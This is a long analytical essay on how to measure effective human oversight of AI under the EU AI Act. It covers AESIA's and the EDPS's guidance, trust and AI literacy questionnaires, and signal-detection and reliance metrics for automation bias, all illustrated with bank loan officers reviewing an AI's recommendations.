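### Guidance from Spain, the EDPS and ISO

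Until the standard is ready, organisations can turn to non-binding official guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), wrote a guide to Article 14 as part of a national pilot scheme in which companies try out compliance with the Act. The EDPS paper covers automated decisions more broadly, including those made without AI.

Langer and colleagues expect a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, to inform compliance testing. DIN lists the draft as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" (*Information technology*, 2025) and sells it from €74.40. The comment period in Germany ended on 16 February 2026. ETUC summarises the draft as guidance on human control and monitoring. Neither the title nor ETUC's summary mentions automation bias, the understanding of limitations or a test. The standard would give the software company a presumption of conformity only if it became a European standard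 and the Commission cited it.

The documents from Spain and the EDPS are more specific:

| Source | On automation bias | On the system's limitations | On measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN edition of prEN 18229-3 | Clauses on awareness and testing | Clauses on training material and instructions for use | The headings leave this open |
| AESIA guide | Planted errors and training | Measures from a separate guide on transparency | Evaluation of staff, but no pass mark and no results in the list of documents |
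| EDPS paper | Audits of reliance and checks during work | Training that includes examples of failures | Publication of test results, but no pass mark |

AESIA recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live, or later for training, and analyses how staff respond. AESIA recommends testing with the same kind of data and cases as real work. It advises against using the mode in live operation because the deliberate errors could lead to real mistakes.

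One of AESIA's examples is a system that helps officials award financial aid to families. In forced error mode, it proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs. The official has to identify the mistake, mark it as an error and enter the correct range. At the bank, the test system might recommend a loan to an applicant whose payslips show half the income stated on the form. An officer who approves it has over-relied on the AI, even if they have a training certificate.

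This is much closer to a trial than to a checklist. But AESIA also lists 32 items that can go into the technical documentation, and the only one for forced errors is a set of manuals describing the function. No item covers the results, so the software company could satisfy the list by including the mode and describing it, even if no loan officer ever used it. Similarly, AESIA says that training should come with an evaluation to make sure people have absorbed it, but the only item on the list for this is a document setting out the governance model that the training is part of, so the bank could file its evaluation plan without the scores.

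AESIA doesn't say how many planted errors an overseer should face or how many they should catch. In its examples, catching one is enough to show adequate vigilance. That standard is too lenient, because an overseer who misses half of all errors has a 50% chance of catching a single planted one.

An auditor could make AESIA's approach considerably more useful by also asking for a record of each forced error session. The record would give the date, the software version, the number of errors planted and the number each officer caught. It would also need to include the officers' decisions on correct outputs, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. The bank could still coach its staff before the session, but the record would contain evidence of what they did.

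The EDPS puts more emphasis on measurement. It recommends regular external audits of human oversight, including how far people rely uncritically on a system's output. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement.

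A bank that reports only how often its officers agree with the AI does not show whether they catch its mistakes. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect overseer agrees with it 95 times. So does an overseer who accepts all five wrong recommendations and rejects five right ones.

The EDPS also suggests that, where time allows, overseers record a decision before seeing the system's output, which would give an auditor better evidence. Suppose a loan officer decides to approve an application, sees that the AI recommends refusal and changes the decision to match. The record shows that the output influenced the officer. That isn't necessarily automation bias, because the AI may have pointed out a debt that the officer had overlooked. But the auditor would have a list of changed decisions to examine, which a training record can't provide.

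The EDPS also proposes "awareness checkpoints", short tasks that interrupt routine work to check an overseer's attention. They might be simulated anomalies or questions about a scenario, and they generate data on how attention changes over time. That suits the word "remain" in Article 14. A bank could compare officers' responses in the first and last hours of a shift. If performance collapsed in the last hour, a shorter shift would probably help more than another course on automation bias.

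The EDPS adopts Johann Laux's proposal that organisations share the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. It sees an "urgent need" for standard metrics, because oversight could otherwise become a procedural formality, but it does not propose a metric or a minimum score. The Commission has to develop guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to specify whether a provider needs measured results at all. If it does not, the answer for most providers will depend on the final wording of clause 5.5.2.

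## Questionnaires and tests of understanding

An auditor might question loan officers to find out what they learned from their training, since a training record doesn't show this. Officers can rate themselves, for instance on how much they trust the scoring system or how aware they are of automation bias. They can also answer questions that have right answers, such as which applicants the system tends to misjudge. Both methods cost little, and a bank could question several hundred officers in a week. But self-ratings are poor evidence of what people know or do, and tests with right answers measure several kinds of understanding.

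### Trust scales

Researchers who study how people feel about automated systems mostly use questionnaires. The most common one is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven of them positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, the researcher reverses the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve.

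The scale predates modern AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether it still works when "AI" replaces "system" in its wording. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and the AI failed in one of them. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust was much lower for the failing AI, as it should be, but a single score did not fit the answers. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still imperfectly. A loan officer can find the scoring system reliable and still be wary of it. Averaging all twelve ratings hides that wariness, which is arguably what Article 14 is meant to encourage.

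In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) cut the twelve-statement trust scale to three statements, few enough to answer between loan files. The three cover whether the respondent feels confident in the AI assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. Participants read about an assistant that performed well or badly, rated their trust, and said whether they would follow its recommendation. The short scale predicted these intentions about as well as the full one. In two other studies in the paper, which used the full scale, trust and a few other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions, and trust was the strongest predictor. But no participant had to follow or reject real advice, and McGrath and colleagues call for research that measures behaviour.

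Studies that did measure behaviour found a far weaker link. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averaged 25 correlations between people's stated trust in an automated system and how often they used it or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from an experiment with six participants. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If the same held at the bank, about 55 of every 100 officers with above-median trust would also be above the median for following the system, compared with 50 by chance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a published review of the same question, also found a low average correlation. Most of this research concerns older automation, so the figure could differ for current AI.

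Even a strong correlation would not be enough for an auditor, because these studies counted people as depending on the automation whether the automation was right or wrong. An officer who trusts a good system and follows it may be doing what the bank wants.

Stated trust may be a somewhat better guide to attention. In Patton, people who reported more trust in the automation tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

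Trust scales are more useful for comparing systems than for judging officers. In the experiments Patton reviewed, trust consistently rose and fell with the reliability of the automation. A software company could give one group of officers its normal scoring system and another group a deliberately degraded version. If both groups reported the same trust, the officers probably hadn't noticed the difference, which would be evidence against a provider's claim that its design enables them to notice.

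### The bias blind spot

A bank could ask about automation bias directly, with an item such as "I am aware that I may rely too much on the system's recommendation". Most officers who have taken the course will presumably agree, but people who accept that a bias exists tend to think it affects others more than themselves. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or fellow travellers at an airport.

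In a follow-up study, Pronin and colleagues asked participants who had rated themselves as better than average to read how a bias could have affected their ratings. The participants still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. A training slide about automation bias gives officers much the same kind of description, and may have as little effect on what they believe about themselves.

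One reason overseers can miss their own automation bias is that people look for bias by introspection, but bias tends to operate outside consciousness (Pronin, 2007, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*). For example, a loan officer who has just refused an application on the system's recommendation might remember weighing the applicant's income against the debts, but not deferring to the score. The officer would then be sincere in denying any influence, but the denial would be very weak evidence that there was none.

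An officer who agrees with the awareness item may therefore mean only that automation bias exists. The bank would learn more by asking officers to rate, from 1 to 7, how much the bias affects them and how much it affects their average colleague. Psychologists already measure the blind spot this way with the 14-item *Bias blind spot* scale. For each bias, they subtract people's ratings of themselves from their ratings of the average American, then average the differences.

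An officer who gives colleagues a 5 for bias and themselves a 2 has a gap of 3. That proves little about the individual, who may be less biased than most. But if the average gap among 400 officers is 3, many of them must be wrong, since they can't all be less biased than their average colleague. The bank could compare the average gap before and after a course to see whether officers had started to apply the lesson to themselves.

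This works only while the answers have no consequences for the officers. If officers need a small gap to keep their oversight role, they will quickly learn to give themselves a 5. The 2002 surveys also did not cover automation bias, so someone would first have to check whether officers have the same blind spot about it.

### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Officers may be no better at rating their own knowledge, yet 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales identified in Lintner's 2024 review rely on self-ratings. Only the other three test performance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that people's beliefs about their skill are a different construct from the skill itself.

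Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan to rate their own AI literacy and to take a test of it. The self-ratings included "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". One test question described four classroom tasks and asked which suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The answer was brainstorming new designs for game characters. The correlations between self-ratings and test results ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored close to the average.

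Among the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy before, 75 mildly overestimated themselves, while no such group appeared among the 102 who had not. This doesn't prove that the earlier learning caused the overconfidence, but a bank should not treat higher self-ratings after a course as evidence that the course worked.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other studies with a total of 2,765 participants and found an average correlation of 0.055 between self-rated and tested AI literacy. The uncertainty range, from −0.047 to 0.156, includes zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale, so they are not fully independent. One of them, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus and colleagues, 2025), concluded that subjective and objective AI literacy are separate constructs.

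People also misjudge how well they do when they work with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants solved 13 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated themselves more (a small correlation, 0.21) and did not score any better. The researchers did not test what participants knew about AI, so this last finding concerns people who think they understand it.

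The original experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, and did not have its own comparison group working without AI. The later journal version covered two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom used AI, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Participants could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately, but those who used ChatGPT still overestimated it.

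In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task or how well they did in it. The researchers advise caution about this null result.

One exception is a 13-item questionnaire developed by Lau and colleagues, which covers habits and motives, such as checking claims, more than knowledge. Verí reports that people with higher scores used more varied ways of verifying information and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. It may therefore be better to ask a loan officer "How often do you open the payslips before you confirm a recommendation?" than "Are you aware of automation bias?", provided the officer has no reason to give a flattering answer.

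### Questions with right answers

A test avoids some of these problems because someone other than the officer decides what counts as correct. At the bank, it could include five kinds of question:

| Kind of test | Question for the loan officer | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | For which applicants is the score less accurate, according to the instructions for use? | The instructions |
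| Predicting the output | Here is a new application. Will the system recommend approval or refusal? | A run of the system on that application |
| Predicting errors | On which of these ten applications is the system likely to be wrong? | Files that experts have already checked |
| Judging reliability | Of every 100 self-employed applicants the system recommends for approval, how many fall behind on repayments? | The bank's repayment records |
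| Freezing the task | The screen has gone blank. What income did the payslips show, and did it match the form? | The file that was on the screen |

Recall questions are the easiest to write and mark. The bank has to base them on its own scoring system, because a general AI literacy test covers other things. The Generative AI Literacy Test, for example, has questions on tokenisation and retrieval-augmented generation, which are technical features of language models. Zhang and colleagues object that teachers could get these wrong just because they don't know the terms. A loan officer could also get them all right without knowing that the bank's score is unreliable for the self-employed.

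Evidence from another workplace also favours specific questions. Bogart and colleagues (*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, 2025) built a test around the tasks that people outside IT do with AI at work. Verí reports that, in a US Navy robotics course, a scenario simulating the job revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did. The researchers also asked one group of trainees whether they had ever disagreed with an AI system, and asked for examples. This would be a good question for loan officers, because if an officer can't remember disagreeing with the system in two years, either the system is excellent or the officer isn't checking it.

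Recall questions are a weak test because officers can pass by memorising a page. If they take the test online and unsupervised, a chatbot with a copy of the instructions can pass it for them.

Predicting the system's output is harder to fake. It also has a clear right answer, which is whatever the system recommends, even when people disagree about whether the applicant deserves the loan. The bank should make about half the test cases refusals. If the system approves 80% of applications, an officer who always predicts approval will score about 80% on a random sample without understanding anything. The bank can also learn more by changing one fact at a time. The officer might first predict the result for a nurse with a permanent contract, and then for the same nurse with a third of her income from freelance work.

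But an officer can predict the system's output perfectly and still not know when it is wrong. If neither the officer nor the system accounts for the risk in freelance income, the officer will correctly predict an approval and see nothing wrong with it.

### Predicting where the system fails

Knowing where a system fails is closest to what an overseer needs. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, introduced the idea of an error boundary, which separates the cases an AI system gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants inspected objects on a simulated production line with advice from an AI and had to learn from experience when to override it. They did better when the boundary was simple enough to describe with few features and when the AI failed consistently on the cases beyond it.

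At the bank, "the score is unreliable for people who have been self-employed for less than two years" describes a simple boundary that an officer can learn and apply to a new file. If the errors are scattered among applicants with nothing obvious in common, or if the system is wrong about only some of the recently self-employed, training will not enable officers to predict the errors well.

Test results can therefore reflect the software as well as the staff. If 380 of 400 officers can't identify the files on which the system fails, the most likely explanation is that its errors are hard to predict or that the instructions describe them badly. Either would count against the provider's claim that it enables overseers to understand the system's limitations. If only twenty officers do badly, the bank should look at how it selected and trained them.

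Participants in the production line experiment quickly found out whether a decision had been right, but loan officers learn about a bad approval months later and probably never learn about a wrongful refusal. They can't be expected to discover the error boundary on the job, so the software company has to find it through testing and describe it to them.

As in a forced error session, the score also has to reflect how many sound recommendations the officer marks as wrong.

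### Judging how often the system is right

An officer who overestimates the system's accuracy has less reason to check its recommendations. Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured such misjudgements in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). They compared a language model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read those answers, and called the difference the calibration gap. People tended to overestimate how often the model was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap shrank when the researchers adapted the wording to the model's internal confidence.

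If the bank's system adds a written explanation to each score, a fluent explanation could make a weak recommendation look stronger. The bank could test this by showing officers the same recommendations with short and long explanations and asking how likely each recommendation is to be right.

Practice with a system does not necessarily correct the misjudgement. Before starting, participants in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues expected ChatGPT to solve 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own. After working through all 20 with it, they raised their estimate to 17.7. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants scored with its help.

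That last comparison shows a risk in testing officers while they use an AI assistant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that the AI does well alone on many of the tasks researchers use to observe people working with AI. On such a task, an officer who agreed with everything the AI said could get a respectable score almost entirely because of the software.

An officer who knows that the system is wrong about five applications in 100 may still not know which five. The participants who worked with ChatGPT had this difficulty with their own answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A test should therefore include confidence ratings for individual recommendations as well as an estimate of overall accuracy. An officer who rates every recommendation at 95 may estimate the overall accuracy correctly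 and still have no basis for choosing which files to check.

### Freezing the task

Recall, prediction and reliability questions all concern what an officer knows about the system in general. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s to measure what someone knows about the situation in front of them. Pilots fly a simulator that stops without warning, and the displays go blank. The pilots then answer questions about what was happening, and the researcher checks their answers against the simulator's data. The questions cover three levels: what the pilot perceived, such as the position of another aircraft; what it meant; and what was about to happen.

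A bank could freeze a practice session just as the officer is about to confirm a refusal and ask the officer what income the payslips showed, whether it supported the system's recommendation, and what would happen to the application after confirmation. An officer who knows the score but not the income has probably not read the payslips. This tests for automation bias more directly than a quiz does, because the bias is largely a matter of attention.

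SAGAT suits aviation better than lending in one respect, because a pilot has to keep track of a changing situation, whereas a loan file stays the same and the officer can reopen it. An officer who can't recall a figure may still have checked it. Questions about things a careful reader would remember, such as a mismatch between the payslips and the form, would be fairer than questions about exact amounts.

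Officers who expect a freeze will also read more carefully than usual. The EDPS's "awareness checkpoints" partly avoid this by putting short tasks into routine work, though officers will soon learn to expect those too.

### When the tests disagree

Experiments with explanations of AI decisions suggest that a single easy test cannot stand in for the rest. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues gave people without technical training a table showing how much each factor had raised or lowered a system's individual predictions. Participants formed an impression of how the system worked in general, but they rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel that they understand how something works until they have to show it.

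A software company that asks officers whether its explanation screen helps them understand the score may be measuring this illusion. It should at least wait to ask until the officers have answered some test questions. A drop in their ratings would be a useful result, since it would mean the screen had made them overconfident.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that a test can mislead even when its questions have right answers. In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, they compared types of explanation using two tasks. Some participants predicted what an AI would decide about the nutritional content of meals, and others made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. In the decision task, participants' ratings of trust and preference did not predict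 their performance either.

Both experiments used AI that is now out of date, and better explanations might give different results. Even so, the experiments give the bank a good reason to check its exam before relying on it. It could give the exam to 100 officers, count how many wrong recommendations each accepts over the following months, and see whether those who did well in the exam accept fewer. A provider choosing between two screen designs should compare the decisions officers make with each, because the design that makes the system's output easier to predict may not be the one that helps officers catch errors.

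### What a pass would certify

A good exam would use the current version of the bank's own system, include applications the officers had not seen, and be supervised. Verí warns that recognising vocabulary is "easy to coach and easy to game" and prefers scenarios in which a fact changes partway through. For example, after the officer has accepted a score, the examiner might reveal that the applicant became self-employed in March.

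An officer who passes the exam has shown that they know the system's main weaknesses and can recognise them in a new file. That is direct evidence of the understanding described in Article 14(4)(a), at least on the day of the exam, and of the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires. The exam would also show that the officer knows what automation bias is, but it would hardly show that they "remain aware" of it.

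The obstacle is that people do their best in exams. Industrial psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which people achieve for a short time when they know someone is measuring them, and typical performance, which is what they do the rest of the time. In a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, Paul Sackett and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how fast cashiers were in a short test and how fast they were over an ordinary week.

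The gap could well be wider for loan officers, because an exam also changes what they expect. An officer who gets ten files in an exam knows that some of the recommendations are wrong and looks for them. At the branch, where the system might make only one mistake in five working days, the same officer has little reason to expect one on any given day.

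## Calculating over-reliance from an overseer's decisions

The override rate is the simplest score for officers' decisions, whether they review files in an exam or at the branch. Like the agreement rate, though, it doesn't show whether an officer catches the system's mistakes.

Suppose two bank employees, A and B, each review the same 200 loan recommendations. Experts have checked the files and found that 20 of the recommendations are wrong. Employees can only approve or refuse each loan, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and overriding a right one always causes an error.

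| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Right recommendations overridden, of 180 | 18 | 27 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Catch rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| False override rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 26 | 44 |

Both employees override 30 recommendations. A is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, while B overrides both at the same rate, as would someone choosing files at random.

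### Suspicion and the threshold for acting on it

Signal detection theory gives a way to score this difference. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals, such as a quiet tone, from background noise. Langer and colleagues (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they apply the theory to overseers. Wrong outputs are the signals, and an override is a detection. H is the hit rate, or catch rate, and F is the false alarm rate.

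The theory assumes that every file arouses some suspicion in the officer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a right recommendation can look odd because the applicant has an unusual job, and a wrong one can look normal. The officer overrides the recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold.

This gives two separate quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how far apart the average suspicion is for wrong and right recommendations. The criterion, c, is where the officer sets the threshold:

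d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, which spreadsheets can calculate, converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Sixty per cent lies below a point slightly to the right, so z(0.60) is 0.25, and 10% lies below a point well to the left, so z(0.10) is −1.28.

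For A, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53, and c is −½ (0.25 − 1.28), or 0.51. For B, z(H) and z(F) are both −1.04, so d′ is zero and c is 1.04.

A d′ of 1.53 means that if A compared a randomly chosen wrong recommendation with a randomly chosen right one, A would find the wrong one more suspicious about 86% of the time. For B the figure would be 50%, or chance. Someone with a criterion of zero would be as likely to miss a wrong recommendation as to override a right one. A and B both have criteria above zero, so both are reluctant to override, B more than A.

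Comparing sensitivity and the criterion before and after training can show whether the training merely caused overcorrection. Suppose that after a course on automation bias, A overrides 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12, but also 35 of the 180 right ones instead of 18. Sensitivity is practically unchanged at 1.54, so A is no better at telling which recommendations are wrong, but the criterion has fallen from 0.51 to 0.09, which means A is more ready to override.

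Neither number measures automation bias directly, because the bias could affect both. It lowers sensitivity when an officer stops opening the payslips, and raises the criterion when an officer reads them, notices a discrepancy and defers to the score anyway. Sensitivity also depends on working conditions. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that a badly designed interface or too little time can stop overseers from noticing the relevant cues. A's sensitivity of 1.53 therefore describes how A performed with this screen and this much time per file.

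Langer and colleagues extend the method from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. An officer who is good at spotting shortlists that break the 80% rule could still miss most of those that break another standard.

The tester also has to decide what the signal is. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence to say the theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity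 but did not affect the threshold.

In that experiment the signal was the theme, not an error by the AI, so the results do not show how readily people override the AI. A bank could use the same design, with "this applicant should be refused" as the signal, to learn whether the system makes officers more inclined to refuse applicants in general. A catch rate would not show this.

The formulas don't work if an officer catches every error or none, because z has no finite value at 1 or 0. Testers usually adjust such scores, for example by counting 20 out of 20 as 19.5. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. A tester can check this by asking officers to rate, from 1 to 6, how sure they are that each recommendation is wrong, and calculating H and F at each confidence level.

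### When overriding makes the result worse

A is the better overseer, but the bank would have made fewer mistakes without either employee. The system alone gets 20 files wrong. A corrects 12 of those errors but adds 18 new ones, leaving 26.

This happens because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a false override rate of 10% adds more errors than a catch rate of 60% removes. With the same sensitivity, A could beat the system only by overriding much less often. A's best criterion would be about 1.43. A would then catch only 5 of the 20 errors, override 2 or 3 right recommendations and finish with about 17 wrong decisions. A regulator that looked only at the catch rate would think A had got worse.

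This effect gets stronger as errors become rarer. If only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, an officer with A's sensitivity would make the fewest mistakes by almost never overriding the AI.

That conclusion depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad, which Article 14 does not require. Suppose the 20 wrong recommendations are all discriminatory refusals, while A's false overrides only approve loans that the bank would rather not have made. A introduces 18 mistakes to prevent 12, so A's work is worthwhile if preventing one discriminatory refusal matters more than avoiding one and a half bad loans. Somebody has to decide how the two harms compare, and the bank and the refused applicants may well disagree.

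### Difficult files and biased decisions

A missed 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations. This over-reliance doesn't yet prove automation bias, because the files may have been hard and A might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

To find out, the tester needs to know how A would have decided the same files unaided. The automation bias is the accuracy that A loses because of the wrong advice:

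accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice

Suppose A, working alone, gets 16 of the 20 files right, but gets only 12 right after seeing the wrong recommendations. A's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, a loss of 20 percentage points. If A had also got only 12 right alone, the loss would be zero, and the bank should look into why the files are difficult.

B's catch rate is far lower, at 15%, or 3 of the 20 forms. Suppose the forms that mislead the system also mislead B, who gets only 4 of the 20 right when working alone. The advice then leads B to get one fewer right, a drop of 5 percentage points. B judges loan applications poorly but shows less automation bias than A, so a course on automation bias would help B little.

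The comparison can also show what the employee gains from good advice. Suppose A decides 135 of the 180 files where the system is right correctly alone, and 162 with the recommendation. Over all 200 files, the AI reduces A's errors from 49 to 26, although the system alone would make only 20.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) shows why it is worth measuring overseers' accuracy without AI. On cases where the AI's predictions were accurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 81% of the time with its help and 76% of the time alone. Comparing the two figures shows that the AI helped somewhat, but the clinicians remained well below the model's own 91%.

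Comparisons between groups have the same problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted following incorrect advice as automation bias, which occurred in 9.0% of trials among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Those figures alone can't show that the cadets were less deferential, because the cadets may have been better at the task to begin with. The study included a control group that made its identifications without advice, which is the kind of baseline the comparison needs.

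It is hard to compare an officer's decisions with and without advice on the same file, because an officer who decides it alone on Monday may remember it when deciding with advice on Friday. The tester can use different files, but needs evidence that they are equally difficult. Alternatively, the tester can show each file with advice to a random half of the officers and without it to the rest. This reliably measures the group's average bias, but the tester learns much less about any one officer.

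### Decisions before and after the advice

Another solution is to have the officer decide before seeing the recommendation, as the EDPS suggests, and then revise the decision if necessary. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two measures on this procedure.

Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that the officer kept after receiving wrong advice. Officer A received wrong advice on 16 files that A had answered correctly at first, and kept the correct answer on 12 of them, so A's score is 12/16, or 0.75.

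Relative AI reliance is the share of files on which the officer switched to the right answer, counting only files where the officer was wrong at first and the advice was right. A had 45 such files and corrected 27, so A's score is 27/45, or 0.60.

Schemmer and colleagues report the two scores as a pair because an officer could get a perfect score on one by always following the AI, or on the other by always ignoring it. They leave out files where the officer's first decision matched the advice. If A wants to approve a loan and the system recommends approval, the final approval doesn't show whether A relied on it. In the example, this removes 139 of the 200 files and leaves 61 disagreements.

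The excluded files include four on which A and the system made the same mistake. Four customers got the wrong decision, and neither score reflects it. Leaving these files out makes sense when studying how people respond to advice, but it is a serious gap when judging whether oversight protects applicants.

The researchers tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants kept 72% of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed, but accepted only 30% of its advice when it correctly disagreed. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants accepted 39% of this correct advice, and the share of right answers they kept hardly changed. The larger problem was under-reliance, which a test with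 only wrong advice would have missed.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the human and AI together outperform each of them alone. Their participants did not meet this standard, and neither does A. With the system, A gets 87% of files right, which is better than A's 75.5% alone but worse than the system's 90% alone.

Even when first decisions are recorded, the choice of denominator can greatly change the over-reliance rate. Wrong advice made A abandon four right answers, which is 2% of all 200 files, 20% of the files with wrong advice, and 25% of the files where A was right at first and the advice was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, before and after seeing AI advice. They dropped 38 right answers because of wrong advice, and the researchers reported an automation bias rate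 of about 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among the cases where the error was possible.

The same study found 29 switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a right answer, but it appeared to make the resulting mistakes larger, which counting yes-or-no decisions would not have shown.

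Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues or close variants of them, and ten others counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. By the simple count, A over-relied on 8 of 20 files, or 40%. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, it was 4 of 16, or 25%. A provider that could choose its measure after seeing the results could easily make them look better. Only two of the 22 experiments tested people with relevant expertise or experience of the AI, so the review offers little guidance on what scores to expect from loan officers.

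### Relying too little and choosing badly

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare the officer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same file, the officer's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. They object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because if the system is usually right and nothing in the file hints at a mistake, following it is sensible even when it proves wrong.

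When an officer's first answer matches the AI's recommendation, the final decision can't show whether the officer relied on the AI, so Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. Officer A's first answer differed from the recommendation on 61 files. A followed the AI on 31 of them, correctly on 27 and wrongly on 4, which gives a reliance level of 51%.

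The calculation then compares four scores:

| Score | How it arises | Right decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the better of the two, here the system | 180 |
| Benchmark | Follow whichever is right in every disagreement | 196 |
| Benchmark at A's reliance level | Follow the system in only 31 disagreements, but choose them perfectly | 182 |
| Actual result | A's final decisions | 174 |

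The benchmark is 196 correct decisions because A and the system were both wrong on four files. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the system only 31 times, as A did, would get 182 right. The system is right in 45 of the disagreements, so this person would have to reject good advice 14 times. Those 14 lost decisions are the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too rarely. A got 174 right, eight fewer than the ideal decision-maker, because A sometimes followed the system on the wrong files. These eight lost decisions are the discrimination loss.

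Together with the four shared mistakes, this accounts for all 26 of A's errors. Guo and colleagues make losses comparable across experiments by dividing each one by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 16 decisions here. A's reliance loss is then 0.875 and its discrimination loss is 0.5. The sum is above 1 because A did worse than the baseline.

They also use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Here, the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 45 of 61 cases, or 74%. By this definition, A under-relies on the system, despite having accepted eight wrong recommendations. A stern warning about automation bias would probably make A reject even more good advice. It would be more useful to help A recognise the system's weak points, for example with a list of the kinds of applicants it misjudges.

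Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on the AI. Participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

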